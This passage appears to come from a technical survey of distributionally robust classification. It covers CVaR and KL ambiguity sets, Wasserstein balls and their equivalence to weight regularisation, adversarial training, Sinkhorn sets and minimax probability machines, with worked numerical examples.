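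Most other f-divergences behave like the chi-square divergence when the radius is small, because a smooth f is close to a parabola near t = 1. The KL divergence is then about half the chi-square, so the worst-case risk is about m + √(2r) × sd. At the KL radius of 0.018 this formula gives 0.92 against a true value of 0.93, and at 0.49 it gives 1.65 against 1.73. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) proved such an expansion in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* for radii that shrink in proportion to 1/n, and Lam obtained a version for one divergence at about the same time. Duchi and Namkoong (2016) showed in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* that the formula becomes exact with enough data, because the weights stop reaching zero.

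When the ambiguity set is small, robust training is roughly ERM plus a penalty on the standard deviation of the losses. If that penalty were added directly, an optimiser could get stuck, because the standard deviation of a convex loss need not be convex in the classifier's parameters. The worst-case risk is a maximum over weighted averages of the losses, so it is convex whenever the loss is. *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) notes that the sign of the penalty flips if the learner plans for the best distribution in the set instead of the worst, as in the optimistic remedy for contaminated data. The pessimistic learner gives extra weight to any example with a high loss, even if its label is wrong.

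### Training with small batches

Computing the exact worst-case weights requires the loss on every training example before every step. Ordinary training avoids this by using a small random batch at each step, whose average gradient matches the full-data gradient on average. Finding the worst-case weights within each batch gives a biased gradient, because some batches contain no hard examples for the adversary to upweight.

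Suppose we draw batches at random with replacement from the same four losses, again with α = ½. A batch of one leaves nothing to reweight, so the method is ERM and the average result is the plain mean, 0.75. The average CVaR is 1.18 for batches of two and 1.26 for batches of four, still below the true 1.35. Levy and colleagues prove that for f-divergence sets the average batch estimate never exceeds the worst-case risk. For CVaR the shortfall is at most a constant times B/√(αn), where n is now the batch size and B the largest possible loss. Quadrupling the batch size halves this bound, which doesn't depend on the size of the training set. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) derives bounds for policy learning (choosing actions from past records), where the bias for KL sets also shrinks with the square root of the batch size.

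Levy and colleagues also give a method that matches the bias of a large batch with nearly as little computation as a small one. The algorithm draws the batch size at random, with each doubling half as likely as the one before. It computes the gradient on a small base batch and adds a correction. The correction is the gradient on the drawn batch minus the average of the gradients on its two halves, with this difference divided by the probability of drawing that size. On average, the correction equals the difference between the gradient on the largest batch and the gradient on the base batch. With a base of 10 and a maximum of 10,240, the algorithm uses an average of only 110 examples per gradient estimate.

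This multilevel method is theoretically the best possible for CVaR, up to logarithmic factors, but it was too noisy in practice. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and a mixture of 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits. In their timing runs, the multilevel method never came within 2% of the best objective value, while plain batches of 50 to 5,000 examples did. These batches took 27 to 36 times less work than the full-batch method on ImageNet and 9 to 16 times less on the digits. The bias was mostly negligible for batches of more than ten examples, far below the worst-case bound.

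The gains appeared mainly in the logarithmic loss, as in the clinic example. The loss on the worst group of digits was 17.5% to 27% lower than with ERM, while accuracy on that group improved only a little. On ImageNet, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about four points, and average accuracy dropped by about one point.

The proofs assume convex losses, so they don't cover neural networks. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses the bias bounds to analyse training for non-convex losses with a fixed radius. Other recent work deals with practical problems, and the exponential in the KL weights is a persistent one. For a fixed λ, the learner can remove the bias by dropping the logarithm from the dual and minimising the average of exp(ℓ/λ). But a loss of 10 at λ = 0.1 then contributes e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for a standard 32-bit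 floating-point number.

Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, replace the KL divergence with a similar divergence that also caps the weights. If c is the cap, the density ratio of an example is eᵘ/(1 + eᵘ/c), where u = (ℓ − η)/λ. The algorithm learns the threshold η along with the classifier. The ratio is close to the KL value for low losses and levels off at c for high ones. The objective is a plain average over examples, so small batches give unbiased gradients. As c grows, the method approaches the KL set, and as λ shrinks to zero, it approaches CVaR with α = 1/c. In a regression test on house prices, it usually did better than batch-wise KL weights when batches were small, and about equally well with batches of 1,000. The learner has to tune c, since a low cap distorts the objective and a very high one slows training.

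Exact worst-case weights can also mislead a neural network early in training, when a high loss may only mean that the network hasn't learned the example yet. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ALSO, an algorithm that updates the weights gradually. After each batch, ALSO multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the loss, pulls the weights partway back toward their starting values and rescales them to sum to 1. It updates the network with Adam, the step-size rule that most deep learning uses, and can assign one weight to a whole class or data source. The paper reports that ALSO outperformed both ordinary training and earlier DRO methods on tasks that included unbalanced classes and tabular data.

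With CVaR at a small α, most examples in a random batch have zero weight, so the computation spent on them is wasted. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) instead draws batches from an approximate worst-case distribution and corrects the gradients as that distribution changes.

### Inputs never seen in training

A better algorithm does not enlarge the ambiguity set. Suppose ten of the clinic's records have low readings, and that at the original rate of illness, one in ten patients with low readings is ill. There is a 35% chance that all ten patients are healthy. If they are, the adversary cannot produce an ill patient with a low reading at any radius, because it can only reweight the existing records.

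If continuous measurements have a true distribution with a smooth density, it gives zero probability to any finite list of points. It therefore lies outside every KL set centred on the sample, and the guarantee for distributions inside the set doesn't apply to it directly. Asymptotic results of Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong show that the worst-case risk can still serve as an approximate upper confidence limit on the true risk. This limit accounts for sampling error but doesn't protect against new kinds of input in deployment. Two classifiers that give the same scores on all the training examples have the same worst-case risk, even if they disagree on every other input.

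## What does the classifier learn when the adversary may move the data?

An adversary that can move the data can create cases that aren't in the clinic's records, for example by lowering an ill patient's middle reading. The classifier must then do well near the training examples as well as on them. For linear classifiers, training to meet this requirement often amounts to adding a familiar penalty on large weights. For neural networks, it leads to a version of adversarial training.

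### The Wasserstein ball and its dual

The ambiguity set is now a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution whose Wasserstein distance from the training sample is at most the radius ρ. To reach such a distribution, the adversary starts with a mass of 1/n on each example and carries it elsewhere. It may split an example and send the parts to different places, as long as the average distance the mass travels is at most ρ. A common distance between two examples is

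d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ + κ if the labels differ, and ‖x − x′‖ if they agree

Here ‖·‖ is a norm, a measure of length, and κ is the penalty for changing a label. An infinite κ keeps all labels fixed. A smooth distribution lies outside every KL set around the sample, but a large enough Wasserstein ball contains it if κ and the distribution's average distance to the sample are finite.

The worst case again reduces to a search over one price. Let λ be the price per unit of distance. Any plan within the budget has an average distance of at most ρ, so

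risk ≤ risk + λ(ρ − average distance)

The right-hand side is λρ plus an average over the examples of the loss at the destination minus λ times the distance travelled. The adversary can do no better than send each example to the place where that difference is largest. For every λ ≥ 0, therefore,

worst-case risk ≤ λρ + (1/n) Σ max over z of {ℓ(z) − λ d(z, zᵢ)}

where zᵢ is the i-th training example. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, state a theorem by Blanchet and Murthy that the best λ turns this into an equality when the loss and the cost of moving are continuous. In effect, the learner replaces each example with the worst nearby point, where the adversary pays for distance.

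### Linear classifiers and the penalty on weights

A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. The margin of an example with label y = ±1 is m = y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − m), so it is zero once the margin reaches 1. When the margin falls by 1, either loss rises by at most 1.

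Suppose the labels are fixed. A move of length 1 can change the score by at most the dual norm of the weights,

‖w‖\* = max of w·u over all moves u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1

If λ is at least ‖w‖\*, no move is worth its price, so every example stays where it is and the bound equals λρ plus the ordinary risk. If λ is lower, the adversary gains without limit by going further and further in the worst direction, and the bound is infinite. The best price is therefore λ = ‖w‖\*, which gives

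worst-case risk = (1/n) Σ ℓ(mᵢ) + ρ‖w‖\*

In *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015), Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved this for the logistic loss. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017), Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani extended it to the hinge loss and other convex losses of bounded slope. Penalising the size of the weights is a standard remedy for overfitting, known as regularisation. The radius acts as the penalty's coefficient, and how the adversary measures distance determines which norm the learner penalises.

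Take w = (2, 1) and a radius of 0.1.

| Distance between inputs | Worst move of length 1, up to sign | Dual norm of w | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate change | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.30 |
| Euclidean | (0.89, 0.45) | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| Sum of coordinate changes | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.20 |

The first row suits a learner who fears that all measurements may drift at once. Its penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which drove the weights on the 100 weak features to zero in the earlier Gaussian example. The Euclidean penalty is the length of the weight vector, whereas support vector machines usually penalise the squared length. No ball of this kind produces the squared penalty directly, but for every radius some coefficient on the squared length gives the same classifier.

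The distribution that produces the penalty can be very strange. Suppose there are 100 examples, all with margins of 3 under w = (2, 1), so the hinge loss is zero. With a Euclidean radius of 0.1, the adversary can move one example 10 units, which raises that example's loss to 20.4 and the average loss to 0.204. If it instead moves only a thousandth of that example's mass, it can move it 10,000 units, and the average loss is 0.22359. The adversary approaches the limit of 0.22361 by moving less and less mass further and further.

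Many real measurements cannot take such values. Pixel brightness has a fixed range, and blood glucose cannot be negative. Excluding impossible inputs from the ambiguity set cannot increase the worst-case risk, so the simple penalty formula becomes an upper bound. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a convex program that computes the exact worst case under such limits for the hinge loss and other piecewise linear losses.

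### When the adversary may change labels

With a finite κ, the adversary can also flip a label. Under the logistic loss, a flip raises the loss of an example with margin m by exactly m, because log(1 + eᵐ) − log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = m. For the same cost, moving the features raises the loss by at most κ‖w‖\*. Flipping is therefore the better use of the budget when m exceeds κ‖w‖\*, which means that the example is on the correct side and further than κ from the decision boundary. The worst-case risk becomes

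min over λ ≥ ‖w‖\* of { λρ + (1/n) Σ ℓ(mᵢ) + (1/n) Σ max(0, mᵢ − λκ) }

The last term penalises very confident correct predictions. Suppose κ = 1, the Euclidean radius is 0.1 and w = (2, 1) as before. Of 100 examples, 20 have margins of 5 and the rest have margins below 2. The radius allows 10 units of movement in total, enough to flip the labels of ten examples with margins of 5. Each flip adds 5 to the total loss, so the average loss rises by 0.5, more than twice the 0.22 that moving the features could add.

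As κ grows, the last term disappears, leaving ordinary regularised logistic regression. Using the usual penalty therefore amounts to trusting the recorded labels completely, which the 2015 and 2017 papers both call untenable in most applications.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues' tests support a finite κ, though the gains are often small. They trained linear support vector machines to distinguish pairs of similar handwritten digits, using 500 training images and 12,000 test images in each of 100 trials. Setting κ to 0.25 gave the best accuracy at every radius. In a second experiment they chose all settings by cross-validation, which tests candidate settings on held-out parts of the training data, and used kernels, which let a linear method draw curved boundaries. With a polynomial kernel, letting the adversary flip labels raised accuracy from 95.2% to 97.0% on 3 versus 8, and from 95.0%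 to 96.5% on 4 versus 9. With a Gaussian kernel the gains were 0.1 to 0.2 points, no larger than the typical variation between trials. The training and test images came from the same collection, so these experiments measure learning from few examples and don't test a shift between training and test data.

### Where the match with regularisation fails

The formula so far depends on the type-1 distance, which limits the average distance the mass travels. A type-p distance limits the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance, so larger values of p give long moves more weight. Type 2 limits the root mean square distance, and under type ∞ no part of any example can move further than ρ.

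The table gives the worst-case hinge risk for w = (2, 1), a Euclidean radius of 0.1 and fixed labels.

| Ball | All margins equal 3 | All margins equal 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary risk) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Type 1 | 0.224 | 0.724 |
| Type 2 | 0.006 | 0.724 |
| Type ∞ | 0 | 0.724 |

When every margin is 0.5, any small move raises the loss at the full rate, so all three balls add the same penalty. When every margin is 3, an example must move about 0.9 units before its hinge loss rises. The type-2 adversary does best by moving 0.3% of the mass by 1.8 units, which barely raises the risk. The type-1 ball still adds the full penalty, because its adversary can move examples any distance.

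In *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wu, Li and Mao (2022) proved that for p above 1 and a convex loss, worst-case training is equivalent to ordinary risk plus a multiple of ρ‖w‖\* for every assumed distribution, radius and set of allowed weights only if the loss is a straight line or an absolute value. The equivalence therefore does not hold in general for the hinge and logistic losses.

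Losses that grow faster than a straight line fail differently. The squared hinge loss has an infinite worst-case risk under type 1, because the loss at a distant point outgrows the cost of getting there. Under type 2 it has a neat form,

worst-case risk = (√(average squared hinge loss) + ρ‖w‖\*)²

Wu and colleagues found four families of loss that obey a formula of this shape, with p-th roots and powers for type p. They also proved that, among non-negative convex losses that are the p-th power of a function of bounded slope, no others obey it in general. The exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, which the classification method AdaBoost uses, grows too fast for any finite p. Under type ∞ its worst-case risk is the ordinary risk multiplied by exp(ρ‖w‖\*), because the adversary lowers every margin by ρ‖w‖\*.

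### Guarding the error count itself

All these losses are surrogates. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, applied the type-1 ball to the zero-one loss, with labels fixed. The adversary then needs to push a correctly classified example only as far as the decision boundary. Let dᵢ be that distance, with dᵢ = 0 for an example the classifier already gets wrong. The dual becomes

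worst-case error = min over t > 0 of { ρt + (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − t dᵢ) }

The adversary moves the examples nearest the boundary first. Suppose five examples lie at distances 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 from the boundary. The one at distance 0 counts as an error, so the ordinary error is 20%. With a radius of 0.1, the total budget is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Moving the second example to the boundary uses 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 is enough to move three fifths of the third example's weight. The worst-case error is (1 + 1 + 0.6)/5 = 52%.

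At very small radii, minimising this quantity gives a maximum-margin classifier. It makes as few training errors as possible and, among the classifiers that do so, puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest correctly classified example. With equally weighted examples, this holds only while the total budget is too small to move one whole example to the boundary. If that distance can be at most 1 and there are 1,000 examples, the radius must be below 0.001.

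At larger radii the robust classifier maximises the average distance of the closest examples. This average is again a conditional value-at-risk, but over short distances instead of high losses. Its level, the fraction of the mass being averaged, equals the worst-case error. In the example, the closest 52% of the mass lies at an average distance of 0.192, and 0.52 × 0.192 ≈ 0.1, which is the radius. The classifier that maximises this average distance also has the smallest worst-case error at that radius.

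For linear classifiers the problem turns into another penalised loss. Doubling all the weights does not change the predictions, so the learner can rescale w until ‖w‖\* equals t. Then t dᵢ is max(0, mᵢ), and the objective is

ρ‖w‖\* + (1/n) Σ ramp(mᵢ)

The ramp loss is 1 for margins below 0, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of 1, and is 0 for larger margins. Unlike the hinge loss, it never exceeds 1, so a mislabelled point far on the wrong side of the boundary cannot dominate training. But it is not convex, so an optimiser may stop at a suboptimal solution.

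Ho-Nguyen and Wright found that this seldom mattered on simulated data with enough examples. With 40 features, between 6,400 and 12,800 training points were enough for 20 random starting points to all lead to the same solution. They also compared the ramp and hinge losses on 10,000 points with 10 features, after mislabeling roughly 5%, 10% or 15% of the points and moving those points further from the true boundary. As the share of altered points grew, the hinge classifier's error on clean test data rose steeply, while the ramp classifier's error stayed much more stable. This is probably because the ramp loss is capped, a property several earlier authors had used against outliers. The ambiguity set does not explain the result, because its adversary cannot change labels.

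### Neural networks and adversarial training

There is no simple formula for a neural network's worst nearby point, but one can bound how fast the loss changes. If labels are fixed and the activation functions never magnify differences, the network's score changes by at most the product of its layers' norms for each unit the input moves. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use ρ times this product as the penalty, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk under the hinge or logistic loss. The bound can be very loose. In a ten-layer network whose layers each have norm 2, the product is 1,024, though the network's steepest slope may be far smaller.

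Sinha and colleagues search for the worst points directly, and they make the search easier by fixing the price instead of the radius. Their learner chooses a price γ and minimises

(1/n) Σ max over z of {ℓ(z) − γ c(z, zᵢ)}

where c is typically the squared distance. At each step the algorithm draws a training example, runs gradient ascent on the expression in braces to find an altered example, and then updates the network on the altered example. If the loss is smooth in the input and γ is large enough to outweigh its curvature, the expression has a single peak, so gradient ascent finds it quickly. Training then converges, at the usual rate for stochastic gradient methods, to a point where the penalised objective is nearly flat.

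The guarantee requires smooth activation functions. With rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are common but have a kink at zero, finding the worst point is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth alternatives. After training, γρ plus the average penalised loss is an upper bound on the worst-case risk around the sample for any radius ρ. This bound is tightest at the radius the altered examples reached. Sinha and colleagues add a statistical correction to extend it to the population.

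The more common form of adversarial training lets the adversary move every example by up to a fixed distance ε, which corresponds to a type-∞ ball of radius ε. That ball lies inside the type-1 ball of the same radius, so a bound on the worst-case risk over the type-1 ball also bounds the adversarial risk.

The penalised and fixed-distance adversaries distribute their changes differently across examples. Suppose the loss rises by 2 per unit of movement near one example and by 0.1 near another. With a penalty of γ = 5 on the squared distance, the penalised adversary moves an example with slope g by g/(2γ), which is 0.2 for the first and 0.01 for the second. A fixed-distance adversary with ε = 0.2 moves both by 0.2. The penalised adversary concentrates its changes where they raise the loss most, and its radius is the resulting average squared distance moved.

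A fixed distance ε can also leave several classifiers tied. If each one puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary and further than ε from it, they all have zero worst-case error, even if one has a wider margin than the others. Ho-Nguyen and Wright point out that the choice among them then depends on the training algorithm.

Sinha and colleagues' method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods. It matched or beat those methods against changes too small for people to notice. Its proofs cover only small to moderate changes, because a large radius requires a low penalty for moving the data, and with a low penalty the adversary's objective no longer has a single peak. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered data.

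### Smoothing the adversary's plan

The Wasserstein adversary looks for the worst point near each example, however rare that point may be. Sinkhorn sets limit this by using the Sinkhorn distance, which adds to the Wasserstein distance an entropy term that penalizes concentrating mass on one point. The adversary has to spread its mass over a region, and the learner's choice of reference distribution determines which regions are available.

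*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) derives a dual in which a soft maximum replaces the maximum over nearby points:

T log E[exp(ℓ(z)/T)]

Here z is a random point near the training example, with closer points more likely, and T is the penalty per unit of distance times the strength of the smoothing. The formula is the same as for KL sets, except that it averages over a neighbourhood instead of over the training sample.

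Suppose the loss is 0.1 in 99% of an example's neighbourhood and 2.3 in the remaining 1%. If the rare points are close enough that the penalty for moving to them is negligible, the Wasserstein adversary moves the example there and its loss becomes 2.3. The soft maximum is 0.18 at T = 1 and 1.84 at T = 0.1, and it approaches 2.3 as the smoothing T shrinks to zero.

*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports that its worst cases are more reasonable and less conservative than those of Wasserstein balls, and that its method is tractable for a wider range of losses. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) is about control, not classification, but it also treats being able to shape the worst case through the reference distribution as the main advantage. For example, a clinic could use a reference distribution that gives no probability to impossible blood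 readings.

The smoothing adds a second setting to tune, and small batches give biased gradients, as with KL sets. Wang (2025) notes in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* that proofs for dual-based algorithms often need a bounded loss. The hinge and logistic losses are unbounded when the inputs are unbounded. Dual-based algorithms also give the worst-case distribution only indirectly. Wang's algorithms sample from that distribution during training, so the learner can also use it for stress tests.

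### Is this only regularisation under another name?

For a linear classifier with the hinge or logistic loss, fixed labels, unrestricted inputs and the type-1 Wasserstein distance, worst-case training and penalised training minimise the same function, so they produce the same classifier. Choosing the radius by cross-validation is then the same as choosing the penalty weight by cross-validation, which users of penalties already did.

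Defenders reply that the robust view explains the penalty. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that the usual probabilistic justifications rest on somewhat arbitrary prior beliefs about the weights, such as that they follow a Gaussian distribution. In the robust view, each norm instead corresponds to a kind of data error, and the coefficient is a distance. The robust view also provides a guarantee for every distribution within that distance.

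This improves our understanding, but the guarantee is less informative than it sounds. The penalty is the same for every sample, however well the classifier separates the classes, because it allows for an adversary that moves a tiny amount of mass very far. A radius chosen for its accuracy on held-out training data gives no information about how far the deployment distribution might be from the training distribution.

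Robustness matches norm regularisation only in narrow cases. The match breaks when the adversary can flip labels, the inputs are bounded, or the distance is of higher order, and for neural networks the norm penalty is only an upper bound. In *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, Chu, Lin and Toh (2024) give broad conditions under which the worst case still reduces to some penalised form, which they value because it is much easier to compute. Many of these robust methods are therefore regularisation in a loose sense, but with a penalty or loss that the learner would probably not have chosen otherwise, such as the ramp loss, which does not come from adding a norm to the hinge loss.

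## What if the set is built around a parametric model, such as Gaussian classes?

A learner who models each class as a Gaussian estimates its mean and covariance matrix. These estimates may be good even if the classes are not Gaussian. The learner can then keep the estimates and guard against every distribution with those means and covariances. A learner who also doubts the estimates can let them vary, or can guard against every distribution in a ball around the fitted one.

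### Keeping only the means and covariances

*A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) developed the minimax probability machine for a set that contains, for each class, every distribution with a given mean and covariance. The linear version predicts one class when a score a·x is above a threshold b and the other when it is below, so the adversary can increase the error only by changing the distribution of the score.

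Take the class that belongs above the threshold, and suppose its mean score lies d standard deviations above b. Let Z be the number of standard deviations by which an item's score falls short of that mean. Then Z has mean 0 and variance 1, and the classifier makes an error when Z is at least d, counting a score exactly on the threshold as an error. For any u ≥ 0, an error implies that (Z + u)² is at least (d + u)². The average of (Z + u)² is 1 + u², and a non-negative quantity with average A can reach a level L at most a fraction A/L of the time, so

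probability of error ≤ (1 + u²) / (d + u)²

The right-hand side is smallest at u = 1/d, where it equals 1/(1 + d²), the one-sided Chebyshev bound. No smaller bound holds for every shape, because one distribution reaches this one. That distribution puts probability 1/(1 + d²) exactly on the threshold and the rest on the safe side of the mean, 1/d standard deviations away.

Suppose there is one feature with variance 1 in each class, and the class means are +1.5 and −1.5. The threshold is 0, so each mean is d = 1.5 standard deviations from it. If the classes are Gaussian, the classifier is right 93.3% of the time. If they can have any distributions with these means and variances, its guaranteed accuracy is 1 − 1/(1 + d²) = 69.2%. In the worst case, 30.8% of class +1 sits at 0, where it counts as misclassified, and the rest sits at 2.17.

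Milder assumptions about shape recover much of the difference. *Optimally Training a Cascade Classifier* gives the constraint for several families of distributions, in a 2010 treatment that runs from arbitrary shapes to Gaussians. For d = 1.5, the classical inequalities give these guarantees:

| Assumption about the shape of each class | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2% |
| Symmetric | 77.8% |
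| Symmetric with a single peak | 90.1% |
| Gaussian | 93.3% |

Most of the loss therefore comes from distributions that are lopsided or have several peaks. A learner who can rule these out by looking at the data loses only about three points by dropping the Gaussian assumption.

### The same classifier with a different guarantee

With several features, the machine chooses the weights a and the threshold so that the boundary is as many standard deviations as possible from both class means. At the best threshold the two distances are equal, and their common value is

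κ = a·(μ₁ − μ₂) / (√(a·Σ₁a) + √(a·Σ₂a))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means and Σ₁ and Σ₂ the covariance matrices. The guaranteed accuracy for each class is κ²/(1 + κ²). Geometrically, an ellipsoid with the shape of each class's covariance grows around each mean at the same rate until the two touch, and the boundary passes between them at that point. Finding a is a convex problem that takes about as much computation as training a support vector machine.

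If the covariances are equal, the denominator is 2√(a·Σa), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best weights are a = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂). Linear discriminant analysis, the standard classifier for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, uses the same weights. If the classes are also equally common, the thresholds match too, so dropping the Gaussian assumption lowers the guarantee without changing the classifier.

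*Minimax Probability Machine*, an earlier version of the work by Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, explains why assuming Gaussian classes leaves the hyperplane unchanged. Under the Gaussian assumption the accuracy is Φ(κ) instead of κ²/(1 + κ²). Both formulas increase with κ, so the same hyperplane maximises both. This also holds for unequal covariances, provided the learner considers only linear rules and judges each by its accuracy on the class where it does worse.

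The paper reports tests of the machine on five standard datasets, averaged over 50 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data. The Gaussian column below is approximate because its values are Φ(κ), with κ implied by each average guarantee.

| Dataset | Guarantee, any shape | Gaussian prediction | Test accuracy | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (simulated) | 80.2% | 98% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
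| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 99% | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 91% | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 75% | 73.8% | 70.1% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 90% | 75.1% | 75.9% |

The Gaussian formula overestimated accuracy on all five datasets, and the shape-free guarantee underestimated it. On the diabetes data, the guaranteed accuracy is below 50%, while the Gaussian prediction is about a point too high. On sonar, the Gaussian prediction is 15 points too high, probably because the learner must estimate two 60-feature covariance matrices from fewer than 200 examples, which gives poor estimates.

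Both columns are calculated as if the estimated means and covariances were exact. The 2002 paper allows for errors in these estimates with a simple change to the problem's inputs. In the one-feature example, if each estimated mean may be wrong by 0.2 standard deviations, the boundary may be only 1.3 standard deviations from the true mean, and the guarantee drops to 62.8%. More data would shrink this allowance but never raise the guarantee above 69.2%, because the set would still contain every distribution with the right mean and variance.

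### Minimax risk classifiers

The learner can narrow the set by constraining more averages than the mean and covariance. In *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022) let the learner choose any list of bounded features Φ(x, y) of the input and label. The learner estimates the features' averages from the sample as a vector τ and allows an error of λᵢ in the i-th average. The ambiguity set contains every distribution whose averages lie within these margins. Among all classification rules, including randomised ones, the learner then picks one with the smallest worst-case expected zero-one loss over this set.

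Allowing every rule, not just straight boundaries, can raise worst-case accuracy a great deal, even with the set from the one-feature example. The minimax probability machine is the best straight boundary for that set, but an adversary can place 30.8% of each class just on the wrong side of it, which leaves an accuracy of 69.2%. A rule that tosses a fair coin at 0 and becomes gradually more certain until it reaches a fixed answer about 0.9 away gets half of those items right. With suitable probabilities, its worst-case accuracy is 84.6%. If the classes turn out to be Gaussian, its accuracy is about 90.6%, compared with 93.3% for the minimax probability machine.

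Mazuelas and colleagues prove that the best rule depends on the features only through a vector of weights μ, and that the learner can find these weights by minimising

1 − τ·μ + φ(μ) + Σ λᵢ|μᵢ|

Here φ(μ) is the largest value of (Σ Φ(x, y)·μ − 1)/|C| over all inputs x and all non-empty sets C of labels, where the sum runs over the labels in C. The classifier gives label y a probability proportional to Φ(x, y)·μ − φ(μ), or zero if that is negative. The last term in the objective is there because the adversary can shift the i-th average by λᵢ in the harmful direction, as it shifted the means in the earlier example with 101 features. Features with poorly estimated averages therefore get small or zero weights. *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions* (2023) uses this property and notes that a subset of the features is enough to reach the best worst-case error.

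The minimum of the objective is the worst-case error, so training also produces the guarantee. A user who dislikes random answers can always take the most probable label. This at most doubles the error, because when the most probable label is wrong, the right label had a probability of at most one half. The one-feature example reaches this limit, with the error rising from 15.4% to 30.8%.

Earlier work on the worst-case zero-one loss usually held the distribution of the inputs fixed at the training sample. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) showed that under this restriction the log loss gives logistic regression, while the zero-one loss gives a new linear classifier. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that this classifier is ERM with a weight penalty and a different surrogate. For two classes and a margin m, the surrogate is the largest of 0, (1 − m)/2 and −m,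 which is close to the hinge loss. A set with this restriction excludes the true distribution, as does a KL set around a sample of continuous measurements, so it offers no direct guarantee.

The choice of features takes the place of the parametric model. Even when the averages are known exactly, a short list of features leaves many distributions in the set, so the guaranteed error stays above the lowest possible error. In the one-feature example, the guaranteed error is 15.4%, while the lowest possible error for Gaussian classes is 6.7%. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that this gap disappears as the sample grows if the list of suitable random features grows with it. But more features make it harder to be sure of all the averages at once.

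With 1,000 records, two classes and 1,000 features no larger than 1, the set needs a margin of 0.15 around each average to contain the true distribution with 95% confidence, by their simplest formula. Their experiments used 0.3 standard deviations divided by √n, which is about 0.005 for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5. With margins this narrow, the true distribution is probably outside the set, so the computed worst-case error is an estimate of the real error and not a guaranteed upper limit. They show that the real error can exceed this estimate by at most the sum, over all the averages, of the part of each average's error that its margin doesn't cover times the absolute value of its weight.

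Mazuelas and colleagues compared methods on ten standard datasets with 20 random splits each. The computed worst-case error was typically within about 5 percentage points of the randomised rule's real error, and within 10 points for the version without randomisation. Averaged over the datasets, the version without randomisation had an error of 17.4%, against 17.1% for a support vector machine tuned by cross-validation. Wasserstein-robust logistic regression with one fixed radius had 20.9%, though tuning the radius for each dataset might have lowered this. Training and test data came from the same source, so the experiment did not test protection against a change in the population.

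### Uncertain means and covariances

Small samples give especially poor estimates of covariances. In *Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, Kim, Magnani and Boyd let the means and covariances vary within a convex set and keep the criterion of ordinary discriminant analysis, the Fisher ratio. This is the squared difference between the two classes' mean scores divided by the sum of their score variances. They prove that a saddle point exists, so the learner can find the means and covariances in the set that make the classes hardest to separate and then apply the ordinary formula to them.

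The solution is especially simple when each covariance matrix may differ from its estimate by a matrix E whose entries have a root sum of squares of at most δ. For weights w, the change in variance w·Ew is at most δ‖w‖², and some E reaches this limit. The worst case is therefore the same as adding δ to the variance of every feature. Suppose two features have mean differences of 2 and 0.2, and their estimated variances, summed over the classes, are 2 and 0.02. The ordinary weights are 2/2 = 1 and 0.2/0.02 = 10, so the feature with the smaller mean difference dominates because its estimated variance is so small. If δ is 0.1 for each class, the weights become 2/2.2 and 0.2/0.22, both about 0.91.

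Kim and colleagues tested the method on the sonar and ionosphere data with 100 random splits for each training size, and set the margins by resampling the training data. The robust version was substantially more accurate for small training sets, but the advantage disappeared as the sets grew. The gain on small sets makes sense because 30% of the sonar data is only 62 examples for 60 features, too few for a stable covariance matrix. The method protects against estimation error, but it would not detect that a class has two peaks.

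With a set for each class's density, the learner can decide separately for each new item x. *Robust Bayesian Classification Using an Optimistic Score Ratio* (2020) derives the worst-case rule when the adversary picks the densities after seeing x. If the classes are equally common, the safest label is the one with the greater product of its largest and smallest possible densities at x. The smallest density can be hard to compute, and the optimistic score of the title uses only the largest.

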